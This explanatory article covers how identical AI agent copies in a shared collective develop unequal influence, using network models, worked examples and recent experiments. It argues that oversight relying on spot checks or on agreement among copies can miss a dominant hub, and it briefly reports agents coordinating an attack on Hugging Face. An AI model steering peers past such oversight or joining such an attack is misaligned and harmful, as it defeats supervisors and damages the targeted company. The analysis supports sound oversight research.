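# Unequal influence among copies of one AI model that share memory and goals

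## What a collective of copies is

A collective of copies is a group of running instances of one AI model, or of closely related versions of it, that exchange information and work towards a common goal. The press usually calls such a group a swarm, a broader term. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, defines a swarm as any group of AIs that work together on a shared goal, which would include unrelated models.

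In human groups, well-connected people tend to have more say than others. It is less obvious that this should happen among copies of one model, which start out identical and have the same goal. Anyone who supervises such a group has reason to ask whether it does happen, how far a well-connected copy could steer the rest, and whether the common goal would make that harmless.

### One model, many instances

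A large language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. A computer runs the model by loading the weights and applying them to some text. Each running session is called an instance, or copy. Two people who open a chat with the same model at the same time are using two instances, and neither instance has access to the other. An operator can start as many instances as the available computing power allows.

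Most of the instances that matter here are agents. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The software passes the model's output to the tool, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. Apart from its weights, an instance works only from its context, which consists of its instructions, the messages it has received, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. The context has a maximum length, which limits how much material an instance can take in.

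Members of a collective share their weights, which gives them the same skills and the same blind spots. They also share a goal and usually most of their instructions. Often they share a memory too, which is a record outside the model that several instances can read and write, such as a folder of files, a database or a message board. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its Antigravity programming tool, describes a group of named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. A note on such a board affects a copy only after that copy opens it and the text enters its context.

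The copies then become different as they work. One that has spent three hours on a single step of a proof has material in its context that no other copy has. Copies may have different roles (one writes code, another tests it) and different positions in the network, with some exchanging messages with many others and some with few. Chance also makes copies differ. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with exactly the same context can therefore write different first sentences. Each then continues from its own text, so the difference can grow.

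Figures in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) suggest that most of what a copy writes stays private. OpenAI set a very large number of agents to work on a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens for every message. Unless the messages were as long as short books, most of that output was never sent to another copy as a message.

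The agents in the same project were identical only in a limited sense. OpenAI had some groups try to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. Partway through, OpenAI moved the agents to a further trained version of the model.

### Three ways to arrange the copies

The simplest arrangement is to run copies in parallel and never let them communicate. An operator might ask a hundred copies the same question and keep the most common answer. No copy can influence another, so unequal influence cannot arise. They may still make the same mistakes, since they all run on the same weights.

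Alternatively, one instance can direct the others by dividing up a job, assigning the pieces and assembling the results. The Indian Express reports in *What a group of AI agents talked about* that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies often divide big assignments among agents to finish them faster. The coordinator has more influence than the other instances by design, and the system's builders know which instance it is. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has offered both this arrangement and a freer one. Geeky Gadgets' *Claude Code Agent Teams Guide* distinguishes the tool's traditional sub-agents from its experimental "agent teams", whose members can message each other and coordinate tasks themselves.

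Copies can also organise themselves, with nobody outside the group deciding who does what or who talks to whom. Hubs could then appear without anyone planning them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a slide from OpenAI's 2025 developer conference still showed multi-agent systems with a strict architecture and a formal hierarchy, but the company's current agents create their own structures to suit the task. In the best-known case, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents formed teams and divided up the work of attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

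Some anecdotal evidence suggests that different models fall into different group structures. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Olam Labs put groups of agents into video games. The testers concluded that in the team contests OpenAI's GPT agents acted more like a hive, while Anthropic's Claude agents had a single leader but decided fairly democratically. A separate group of 50 GPT agents had three hours to build a civilisation, and four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. This informal exercise involved few games and is too little to support a theory, but it does show agents creating roles for each other, including some that serve little purpose.

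Real projects mix these arrangements. In OpenAI's mathematics project, agents could message others only within their own group. Later, the company used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them across groups through new prompts. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance.

Agents in the same chatroom do not necessarily form a collective of copies, because they may not share a goal. The Indian Express describes a dinner in New York for 22 tech founders and investors, during which 14 of their AI agents held a parallel conversation online. These agents did not share a goal. Each was there for its own owner and was prompted at the start to state one request for help and one offer.

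### How large these groups have become

Cooperation between agents comes partly from training. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, said in June 2025 that the AIs of the time were like cavemen, meaning that they worked in isolation and had no civilisation to draw on. Attempts to make agents cooperate had not gone well. Understanding AI, which collected Brown's later interviews, reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to work through problems alone, and incoming messages disrupted them.

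The mathematics project, which began on September 1, 2026, is the largest communicating group that OpenAI has described. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related question about fluids without viscosity, and their success persuaded OpenAI to move agents over from other problems. The group that produced the Navier–Stokes result had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and it reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. International Business Times, in *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, reported that nobody had independently verified the proof at the time of the announcement, although OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The size of the group, which matters more than the proof for the study of collectives, is also OpenAI's own figure.

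Brown said he had no evidence that the project needed so many agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the cost. He gave most of the credit to the strength of the underlying model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, also reported by Understanding AI, are consistent with his view. The largest gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. A group of 100 did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

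This evidence suggests that large groups mainly work faster. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much efficiency they lose as they grow, using a parameter λ that economists apply to human teams. Usually, n workers are taken to make progress n^λ times as fast as one worker, so with λ = 1 speed rises in proportion to the number of workers. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make 100 agents about 10 to 25 times as fast as one. Speed may not be the only benefit, however. In a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and in one task only the team reached the end. Either way, a company that wants results quickly has a reason to run many copies.

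In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a still larger figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its main internal platform, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. But neither that report nor Mint's fuller account, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, describes the 30,000 as one communicating group, and many were probably doing unrelated jobs. Mint does mention that Anthropic's monitoring is meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which suggests that at least some of them interact. The monitoring software examined more than a billion agent decisions in August, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

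### Links, degree and hubs

A small example can introduce the few terms network science uses to describe who is connected to whom. Eight copies of one model, A to H, are looking for a fault in a large program. Copy A keeps the list of what the group has already checked, so B, C, D, E, F and G all exchange messages with it. B and C also message each other because they are working on neighbouring files. H started late and exchanges messages only with G.

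Each pair that exchanges messages forms a link, and this network has eight links. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to. A has degree 6, B, C and G have degree 2, and the other four copies have degree 1. A is a hub, an agent with far more links than most others in its network. If H finds something that D needs, the news reaches D only if G passes it to A and A passes it on.

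If the same eight copies are arranged in a ring, each exchanges messages with its two neighbours. The ring also has eight links, so its average degree is 2, as in the first network. But every copy now has the same degree, and there is no hub. The average degree is therefore a poor measure of how equal a network is, and one has to look at how the links are distributed.

In large networks, links can be distributed far more unevenly than in the example. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, a few members have many times the typical amount. Suppose that 1,000 agents in a network have at least 10 links, and that each time this threshold doubles, only a quarter as many agents meet it. Then 250 agents have at least 20 links, about 60 have at least 40, and about one has at least 320. This pattern is called a power law. An observer who picked a few agents at random would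 most likely see only ordinary ones and underestimate how many links the biggest hubs have.

Links can run in only one direction. For example, a hundred copies may read the posts of one copy that reads none of theirs. A board open to every copy makes links harder to count, because each copy can read every other copy's posts but may read only a small part of them.

### The worry, in four claims

The concern about unequal influence in a collective of copies consists of four separate claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

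1. Copies end up with unequal connections. They start from the same weights, but as they work together a few become hubs and most do not.
2. Connection becomes influence. What a hub writes changes the group's conclusions more than what an ordinary member writes.
3. Shared weights and shared goals do not cancel the effect. A hub can pull the group towards a conclusion that the copies would not have reached if the evidence held by each had counted equally, even though all of them are the same model and pursue the same end.
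4. Oversight that relies on dispersal or on agreement is therefore misled. A supervisor who relies on dispersal assumes that among thousands of copies no single one matters much, so that checking a random few is enough. One who relies on agreement treats a thousand matching answers as something like a thousand separate checks. According to this claim, the random check will probably miss the copies that matter, and the matching answers may all go back to one of them.

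## What influence means in a network, and how to measure it

Testing whether connection leads to influence requires a definition of influence that doesn't include connection. Everyday words like "central" blur the two. A central member of a group may know many others, write messages that many others read, change minds, or be in charge. These tend to go together in human organisations, but they can be completely separate in software.

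### Links, readers, changed minds and authority

One copy might exchange automatic "still running" notices with 300 others, while the software on each side files them in a folder that no copy opens. That copy has a degree of 300, but it changes no conclusions and has no control over anyone's work.

Another copy writes a log of its progress to a shared file, and a start-up script loads the file into the context of every new copy. Hundreds of copies read the log, although its writer has never exchanged a message with any of them. If the log only repeats what the readers already knew, their conclusions don't change.

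A copy can also change conclusions with hardly any links or readers. In the eight-copy network, H is linked only to G, its one reader. If H finds the fault in the program and the news reaches everyone else through G and A, H has settled the question for the whole group.

Authority is separate from influence over what other copies believe. Suppose a ninth copy decides whether a repair goes into the program. It runs the tests, accepts any repair that passes, and sends the other copies no messages. They believe what they would have believed without it, but no repair takes effect until the ninth copy accepts it.

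The mathematics of influence describes how conclusions change, not who has authority. In sociology, *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) draws a similar distinction in a footnote between a network of power, which records possible effects on people's opinions, and a network of influence, which records actual ones. For agents, the actual effect is called realized influence, which is how much an agent's messages change what others conclude, rather than how many agents could read them.

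### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) described a process by which a group could reach a consensus, and much later work starts from it. Every agent holds a view in the form of a number, such as the probability that a proof is correct. In each round, every agent replaces its number with a weighted average of its own number and those of its neighbours. For all agents at once, the rule is

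b(t+1) = W b(t)

where b(t) is the list of everyone's views in round t. W is a table of attention. Its entry Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that agent i gives to agent j's view, and each row of the table adds up to 1. The table stays the same from round to round. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call this kind of updating naive, because the agents just keep averaging and never ask where their neighbours' views came from.

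After one round, each view is a weighted average of the starting views. After two rounds it is a weighted average of such averages, which is still a weighted average of the starting views. However long the process runs, it only mixes what was there at the beginning. Now suppose that every agent can reach every other through some chain of links, and that at least one agent gives some weight to its own view. Then all the agents approach one common number:

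final view = w₁b₁(0) + w₂b₂(0) + … + wₙbₙ(0)

Agent i's influence weight, wᵢ, is the share of the group's final view that the agent's starting view determines. The weights add up to 1. The condition about an agent's own view rules out cases such as two agents that each adopt the other's view and so swap views forever.

Finding the weights takes one more step. If the process starts one round later, it still ends in the same place, so the weights must give the same result when applied to b(1) as to b(0). This produces an equation for each agent j:

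wⱼ = w₁W₁ⱼ + w₂W₂ⱼ + … + wₙWₙⱼ

An agent's weight is the sum of its listeners' weights, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives the agent. An agent therefore gains influence by having influential listeners. Golub and Jackson point out that Google's PageRank system for ranking web pages uses a related measure.

The weights are easy to find when all links run both ways and every agent splits its attention equally among itself and its neighbours. Each agent's count is its number of links plus one for itself, and its influence weight is that count divided by the total for all agents. A listener with many links has more influence to pass on but divides it among more agents. These two effects cancel, so every link adds the same amount of influence. In the eight-copy network, A has a count of 7 out of a total of 24, or 29% of the influence. In the ring, every copy has one eighth.

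### A hub and nine others

Suppose a network has ten copies, with one hub linked to the other nine, which have no links to each other. Each copy's count includes itself, so the hub's count is 10 and each other copy's is 2, for a total of 28. The hub's influence weight is therefore 10/28, or 0.36, and each other copy's is 2/28, or 0.07.

Suppose the copies are estimating how many files in a program contain a certain fault, and the true number is 50. The nine ordinary copies each start with an estimate of 50, but the hub starts with 78.

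| Round | Hub's view | View of each other copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 50 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 64 |
| 2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| End | 60 | 60 |

The hub starts 28 too high, so the group ends 10 too high, which is 28 times the hub's weight. If an ordinary copy had made the same mistake, the group would have ended at 52.

The first two rounds show how the mistake survives. In round 1 the hub receives nine better estimates and almost gives up its own, but each of the nine agents also takes in half of the hub's mistake. In round 2 they all send it back, and the hub treats its own error as if nine sources had confirmed it. An agent could avoid this by tracking where each estimate came from. A language model could in principle do so, but the averaging model assumes that it does not.

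Effective group size summarizes the weights in a single number. Suppose the errors in the starting views are random and independent, have the same variance s², and have no general tendency to be too high or too low. The variance of the group's final error is then s² times the sum of the squared weights. A plain average of N agents has an error variance of s²/N, so setting the two equal gives an effective group size of 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. When weights are proportional to counts, this is the square of the total count divided by the sum of the squared counts. For the ten copies, it is 28²/(10² + 9 × 2²) = 784/136, or about 5.8, which means they average out their errors about as well as six equally weighted copies would.

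Adding more copies to the hub hardly helps. With n copies in total, the effective size is

(3n − 2)² / (n² + 4(n − 1))

For n = 1,000 this is about 8.95. It never exceeds 9, because nine times the denominator is larger than the numerator (by 48n − 40). However many copies join, the hub keeps slightly more than a third of the weight. This group of 1,000 cuts the typical error only to about a third of an individual's, compared with about one thirty-second if all the copies had equal weight.

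In any network, an agent with influence weight w limits the effective size to at most 1/w². A weight of one half caps it at 4, and a weight of 5% caps it at 400.

Hubs in a heavy-tailed network can be much less damaging than this. In the earlier power-law example with 1,000 agents, if links run both ways and attention is equal, the best-connected agent has an influence weight of only about 1.5%, and the effective size is a little over 500. Ordinary agents in that network have many links that bypass the biggest hub, while those in the star (the hub-and-spokes network above) have none.

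Effective size also treats every copy as equally well informed. If a hub knows more, it should have more weight, and the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each agent's error. In the group of ten, the hub has five times the weight of an ordinary copy, which would be ideal if its error variance were one fifth as large. In the group of 1,000, it has 500 times the weight, and it is hard to see what would justify that on a question all the copies have looked into. The calculation also requires the errors to be independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

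### When a growing group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson studied large groups that average in this way, assuming that each agent starts with an independent, noisy but unbiased signal. They found that the group's final view approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, one agent's error continues to affect the result however large the group becomes. The star does not meet this condition, because its hub's influence weight never drops below a third. When links run both ways and each agent gives its neighbours equal weight, the condition fails only if some agent's degree remains a fixed fraction of all the links.

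When attention is unequal, the number of links can be a very poor measure of influence, because a hub with many links can have only modest influence if it gives much of its attention to others. One of their examples has a leader whom everyone else follows. Let f be the share of attention that each follower gives the leader (the rest goes to itself), and let g be the share that the leader gives to all the followers together. The leader's weight is f/(f + g), whatever the size of the group. If f and g are both 1%, the leader has half the influence. If f stays at 1% but g rises to 99%, the leader's weight falls to 1%.

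In another example, the agents form a line. Each gives 90% of its attention to the agent before it and 10% to the agent after it, except that the first agent gives the 90% to itself. Only one other agent listens to the first agent directly, but in a long line the first agent has about 89% of the influence, because everyone's view comes indirectly from that end. The effective size is about 1.25, even with thousands of agents. This is a more extreme version of the case of H, G and A, and counting direct links or direct readers would not reveal the first agent's influence.

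An observer also can't tell from the speed of agreement whether one leader decided the answer. Agents agree at once if they all listen only to one leader, and also if each splits its attention equally over the whole group. In the first case they adopt the leader's starting view, right or wrong, whereas in the second their answer will be close to the truth if the group is large.

The theorem assumes that every agent starts with some evidence. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) relaxes this assumption. When some agents start without a view, each informed agent's weight depends on how many uninformed agents are closer to it than to any other informed agent, and on how well connected those uninformed agents are. A network that would otherwise pool all the signals may then use only a fraction of them. This seems a realistic worry for copies working on a large job, where perhaps three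 have examined a particular question and the rest have not.

### Agents that keep some of their own view

In pure averaging, agents forget their own evidence unless it comes back to them through others. Friedkin and Johnsen studied a version in which the starting view keeps its pull in every round. In its now usual form, the rule for agent i is

bᵢ(t+1) = (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ(0) + aᵢ × (weighted average of the views in round t)

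The number aᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open the agent is to others. *Friedkin–Johnsen Social Influence Dynamics on Networks* (2026) uses the term susceptibility for it. An agent with aᵢ = 0 never changes its opinion, and an agent with aᵢ = 1 follows pure averaging. For a copy of a language model, the anchor might be the test results or files it has read itself, as long as they remain in its context.

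*Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) emphasises that anchored agents may never agree. Each agent's final view is still a weighted average of the starting views, but the weights now differ from agent to agent. One can still average everyone's final views and calculate how much each starting view contributes to that average.

If all ten copies in the star have a = 0.5, the hub that started at 78 settles at 67.5, the others at about 55.8, and the average at 57. The hub's influence weight drops from 0.36 to 0.25, and the effective size rises from 5.8 to 8. Anchoring helps a good deal, but the effective size still levels off at about 25 instead of 9 for very large stars, such as a thousand anchored copies around one hub.

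### Agents that use only part of what they see

All these models assume that an agent uses everything its neighbours send, which is doubtful for a language model with a limited context. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) drops this assumption and separates an agent's exposure to a source from the source's influence on it.

They start with exposure, Eᵢⱼ, which is the share of what agent i receives that comes from agent j. (Older messages can count for less and better ones for more.) They multiply this by the source's social power, pⱼ, which is high when agents that themselves have high power are exposed to j. The product is a score, sᵢⱼ = Eᵢⱼ × pⱼ. The realized influence of j on i is then

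Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/β)

where the sum at the bottom runs over all of agent i's sources. C takes the place of W in the averaging rule.

The parameter β is the attention width. Suppose an agent has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows how much of its attention the agent gives each source.

| β | Score 0.5 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (narrow) | 87% | 11% | 2% |
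| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 (wide) | 37% | 33% | 30% |

As β approaches zero, the agent uses only its highest-scoring source. As β becomes very large, it treats all its sources alike.

Liu and colleagues prove a result for each extreme. When attention is very wide and exposure runs both ways, each agent's influence weight is proportional to the number of sources it is exposed to. This is the same formula as before, so the star stays below 9 even with unlimited attention.

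The result for narrow attention assumes a dominant pair. One agent, h, is the highest-scoring source for every other agent, and h's own highest-scoring source is some other agent, g. When attention is extremely narrow, h and g copy each other and everyone else copies h. The two end up with half the influence each, so the effective size is 2. Agent g gets its half even though only h copies it. When attention is a little wider, the effective size is at most 2/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is an upper limit on the total attention that any agent gives to sources other than its top one. If ρ is one half or less, the effective size is at most 8, however large the group is.

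The theorem's limit of 8 is the same for a group of any size, but a larger group may need narrower attention (a smaller β) to guarantee it, because ρ depends on how many sources an agent has. Suppose every agent's best source scores at least twice as high as its second best. If no agent has more than 10 sources, the theorem guarantees the limit once β is below about 0.24. If some agent has 1,000 sources, β must be below about 0.09.

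If copies count their own views, the star does not satisfy the assumption, because the hub's highest-scoring source is usually the hub itself. The formula then gives the hub nearly all the influence as attention narrows, and the effective size falls towards 1.

Narrow attention makes the biggest difference in networks that look equal. If 1,000 copies can all read each other, the effective size is 1,000 under wide attention, but 8 or less when attention is narrow and a pair of copies dominates. Small differences in score are enough to start this concentration. At β = 0.1, a source that scores 20% higher than another gets about six times as much attention.

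The proofs require a fixed network and starting views with independent, unbiased errors of equal variance. They also require that who influences whom does not depend on the agents' views. The proofs therefore don't cover agents that look for others who agree with them, or messages that spread because they are surprising, though both seem likely in a real group.

Language models may not follow an averaging formula at all. Liu and colleagues show that if no agent strays from the anchored rule by more than δ in a round, and no agent's openness exceeds a, then the real views stay within δ/(1 − a) of the predicted ones. With δ = 2, the gap is at most 4 when a = 0.5 and at most 40 when a = 0.95, but there is no limit when a = 1. The theorem about narrow attention describes what happens as a approaches 1, where this bound grows without limit. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real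 agents herd in that situation, and the team ran several.

In the team's tests, the software decided which peers each agent saw by showing it the smallest set that made up 90% of its realized influence. So β describes how the operator filters messages. Nobody has measured it for a language model that selects which messages to read.

An operator who controls the filter can also use it to even out influence. Liu and colleagues propose giving each source a penalty that rises when the source gets more than an average share of the group's attention and lowers the weight every reader gives it. If the penalties balance attention exactly and all agents are equally open (with a below 1), every influence weight is 1/n and the group's effective size equals its actual size. Equal weights are best when the copies are equally well informed. Otherwise, the operator has to aim for unequal weights, which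 requires knowing which copies are better informed.

### Measuring influence in a running group

Links are the easiest to count, since a message log shows which copy wrote to which. Tracking what each copy read takes more detailed records of which text entered its context. Neither gives an influence weight, which depends on what would have happened if a copy had started with a different view.

A member's influence can be measured by changing its starting view and seeing how far the group's final view moves. In the star, raising the hub's starting view by 28 raised the group's final view by 10, so the hub's weight is 10/28. With AI copies, an operator could save the group's contexts, change the evidence that one copy starts with, run the group again and compare the answers. This can't be done with a human committee, because its members remember the first meeting. Two runs may differ by chance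 alone, so a fair comparison needs many runs of each kind.

That takes a lot of computation for large groups. Fitting a model to the log of a single run takes less. Liu and colleagues do this by estimating each agent's openness and then checking how far its stated views depart from the formula. But a good fit is weaker evidence of influence than a changed outcome, because a copy that moves towards the hub's view may have opened the same file and drawn the same conclusion by itself.

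## How identical copies come to have unequal influence

Hubs could form even among copies with the same weights, instructions and goal, because starting out identical makes the copies equal only on average. If an operator ran the same group a thousand times, and nothing distinguished the copies at the start, each copy would have about the same average influence over the thousand runs. But influence could still be very unequal within each run, just as a lottery has a winner even though every ticket has the same chance.

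Copies may also start out less equal than they look. One might begin a minute before the others, have a coordinating role, or happen to open the file that everyone needs.

### Luck that builds on itself

Suppose copies A and B have each posted a note, and each note has one citation. New copies arrive one at a time, and each cites one of the two notes with a probability proportional to the citations that note already has. If A's note has three citations and B's has one, the next copy cites A's note with probability 3/4. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after George Pólya. It works like drawing a ball at random from an urn, then returning it along with another ball of the same colour.

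The first two readers both cite A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. They both cite B with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one citation each. All three results are equally likely, and the same holds for any number of readers. After n readers, any particular sequence in which A gets k of the new citations has probability

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. A is therefore as likely to get none of the new citations as to get half of them or all of them.

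With many readers, A's share of the citations is about equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. There is a 50% chance that one copy ends up with at least 75% of the citations, and a 20% chance that one ends up with at least 90%, even though the two notes are equally good.

The first few readers largely determine the final shares. A's final share will usually be within about five percentage points of its share after 100 readers. Early readers have less effect if the notes start with more citations. If each note began with ten citations instead of one, the chance that either copy would end up with at least three quarters of the citations would fall from 50% to less than 2%.

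This kind of luck has a less dramatic effect in a large group. If 1,000 copies start with one citation each, the top tenth will end up with about a third of all citations on average, but the leading copy will have less than 1%. If influence were exactly proportional to citations, the effective group size would be about 500.

These results depend on how strongly readers favour popular notes. A more general rule makes the probability of citing a note proportional to its citation count raised to a power r. When r = 0, popularity makes no difference, and when r = 1, the rule is the Pólya urn. If r is below 1, the leading note receives a smaller share of new citations than its share of existing ones, so the two notes' shares slowly drift back towards equality. If r is above 1, the leader receives a larger share of new citations than of existing ones, and from some point on a single note receives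 every new citation.

### Joining early

Groups of copies often grow as they work, whereas the urn has a fixed set of notes. In 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert described a model of growing networks in which each new agent forms m links, choosing each partner with a probability proportional to its degree, the number of links it already has. Agents with many links therefore gain new ones faster, a process known as preferential attachment.

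After t agents have joined, there are about mt links, and the agents' link counts add up to 2mt because each link connects two agents. An agent with k links therefore receives each of the next newcomer's m links with probability k/(2mt), which gives it k/(2t) new links on average. In percentage terms, its number of links grows half as fast as the group, so it doubles each time the group quadruples. The ith agent to join ends up with about m√(t/i) links.

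Early agents would have an advantage even if newcomers chose partners at random, because they would have had more time to collect links. In that case, agent i would have about m(1 + ln(t/i)) links. The table compares the two rules for a group of 1,000 agents in which each newcomer forms 10 links.

| Position in which the agent joined | Links if newcomers favour well-linked agents | Links if newcomers choose at random |
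|---|---|---|
| 10th | 100 | 56 |
| 40th | 50 | 42 |
| 250th | 20 | 24 |
| 1,000th | 10 | 10 |

Most of the 40th agent's advantage comes from its age, so finding that the oldest agents have the most links is not enough to show preferential attachment.

The Barabási–Albert model produces the same power law as the earlier example of 1,000 agents. The biggest hub in that example held only about 1.5% of the influence, and this share shrinks as the network grows. The group would therefore meet Golub and Jackson's condition for approaching the truth. One agent can have lasting power over a large group only if newcomers favour well-linked agents more than in proportion to their links. In the extreme case, every newcomer links only to the agent that already has the most links. This produces a star, whose hub keeps more than a third of the influence however many agents join.

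Among copies of one model, the first to join might post a plan on an empty message board. Later copies read that plan before their contexts contain any ideas of their own, and may organise their work around it.

### Which partners language models choose

In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) provide some evidence on the strength of the preference. They built networks of 200 agents by adding one agent at a time. Each new agent received a description of the existing links and chose an agent to connect with. All the models they tried, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose well-linked agents more often than random choice would.

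According to Papachristou and Yuan, GPT-3.5 had a fairly weak preference for agents with many links, while newer models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to pick the agents with the most links, which led to star-like networks. That looks more like always choosing the most connected agent than like choosing agents in proportion to their links. The networks also changed noticeably when newcomers saw only how many links each agent had, instead of the full structure.

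It is hard to tell from these results exactly how strong the effect is. Papachristou and Yuan fitted a power law to each network. A higher exponent normally means fewer large hubs, but they interpret it as a sign of more hubs when they compare models and fewer hubs when they compare a school setting with others. The models are also old now, and the agents were choosing contacts in an imaginary social network, with no task that would make one contact more useful than another.

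The models' choices depended heavily on what else they knew. Papachristou and Yuan also gave them real profiles from Facebook networks at American universities and asked them to choose among 15 candidates. Similarity then mattered more than popularity, and for GPT-4o mini on the Caltech network its estimated effect was about six times as large. In data from a company's phone network, popularity mattered much more, and the models preferred to link subordinates with managers.

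Copies of one model have no hometowns or hobbies to compare, and a collective at work resembles a company more than a circle of friends. Both differences suggest popularity could matter more among copies than it did in the Facebook test, though nobody has tested this directly. Sharing weights would not prevent unequal influence, because if a model strongly prefers the agent with the most connections, every copy has that preference and they will all tend to choose the same agent.

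### Groups of up to 512 copies

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working on question-answering, programming, planning and reasoning tasks. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, usually GPT-4o-mini, and had the same basic prompt and tools. Agents could hand out parts of a task and revise, contradict or merge what others had written. Venkatesh and Cui collected more than 1.5 million of these interactions across about 98,000 runs.

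They measured concentration by counting claims, meaning individual pieces of reasoning such as a proposed solution or a criticism. The next table gives the share of claims made by the most productive tenth of agents and the effective number of contributors, which would equal the number of agents if all contributed equally.

| Agents in the group | Share of claims made by the top tenth | Effective number of contributors |
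|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 7 |
| 32 | 21% | 26 |
| 128 | 23% | 93 |
| 512 | 29% | 328 |

Contributions became less equal as the groups grew, but even the largest groups were far from having a single leader. The figure for eight agents is less remarkable than it looks, because a tenth of eight is less than one agent, and one agent would make 12.5% of the claims if all contributed equally.

Venkatesh and Cui compare these shares with perfect equality, in which the top tenth would make 10% of the claims. Chance alone would give the top tenth a larger share than that. They report that over 80% of the agents were active in groups of 512. If claims were distributed among the agents at random, with just enough claims for 80% of the agents to make at least one, the top tenth would make about 26% of the claims, not far from the observed 29%. If the agents averaged many claims each, chance would explain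 much less of the inequality, and the inactive agents would need another explanation.

The differences between communication layouts are harder to attribute to chance. With all group sizes pooled, the top tenth of GPT-4o-mini agents made 17% of the claims in a chain, 21% in a hierarchy and 32% in a star. They also made 32% when every agent could communicate with every other, which is the most interesting result for collectives of copies because that layout has no built-in hub. With the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the top tenth made 20% of the claims in a star and only 15% in a fully connected group.

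Venkatesh and Cui attribute the concentration to preferential attachment, in which claims that have already drawn responses draw more of them and the agents behind those claims stay central. But their estimates of this feedback are low, ranging from 0.07 to 0.16 across the four models on a scale where 0 means no feedback and 1 means proportional feedback, as in the Pólya urn. At 0.16, a claim with 100 earlier responses is only about twice as likely to attract the next one as a claim with a single response. Under proportional feedback, it would be 100 times as likely. Feedback this weak would gradually even out a lead between two claims.

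Across the four models, contributions were more concentrated where the feedback was stronger. But four models are too few to establish a cause, and they also differ in ability. The estimates also describe claims, and popular claims need not come from the same few agents. Other causes seem at least as plausible. Agents worked on subtasks that depended on each other, so an agent with an early subtask might have received more responses because others needed its result. In one of the seven layouts, the software also used reputation to choose which peers an agent consulted, which gives successful agents an advantage by design.

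Some of the paper's reporting is also unclear. The text gives the top tenth's excess over an equal share in large groups as 24 percentage points, but the table implies 19. A column labelled "Top-1" gives 4% for groups of eight, which can't be the top agent's share, because the largest of eight shares is always at least 12.5%.

Counting claims does not measure influence. An agent that makes fifty claims nobody uses would rank as a leading contributor, while H in the eight-copy example would add little to the count even if it settled the question for everyone.

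### Roles, information, budgets and search rank

Different instructions can be enough to make some copies more prominent than others. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested this in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* by giving agents on the same model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, one of two roles. Some groups contained explainers and verifiers, for example, and others contained proponents and opponents in a debate.

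Each network began with four unconnected agents, two in each role, and developed over 100 steps. A new agent joined in half of the steps on average. In every step, some agents wrote a paragraph to persuade others to work with them. The receiving agent could refuse, or accept and decide how much text, how many rounds of messages and how much reasoning effort to devote to the exchange. The abstract mentions 100 agents, but the default settings would produce about 54 on average.

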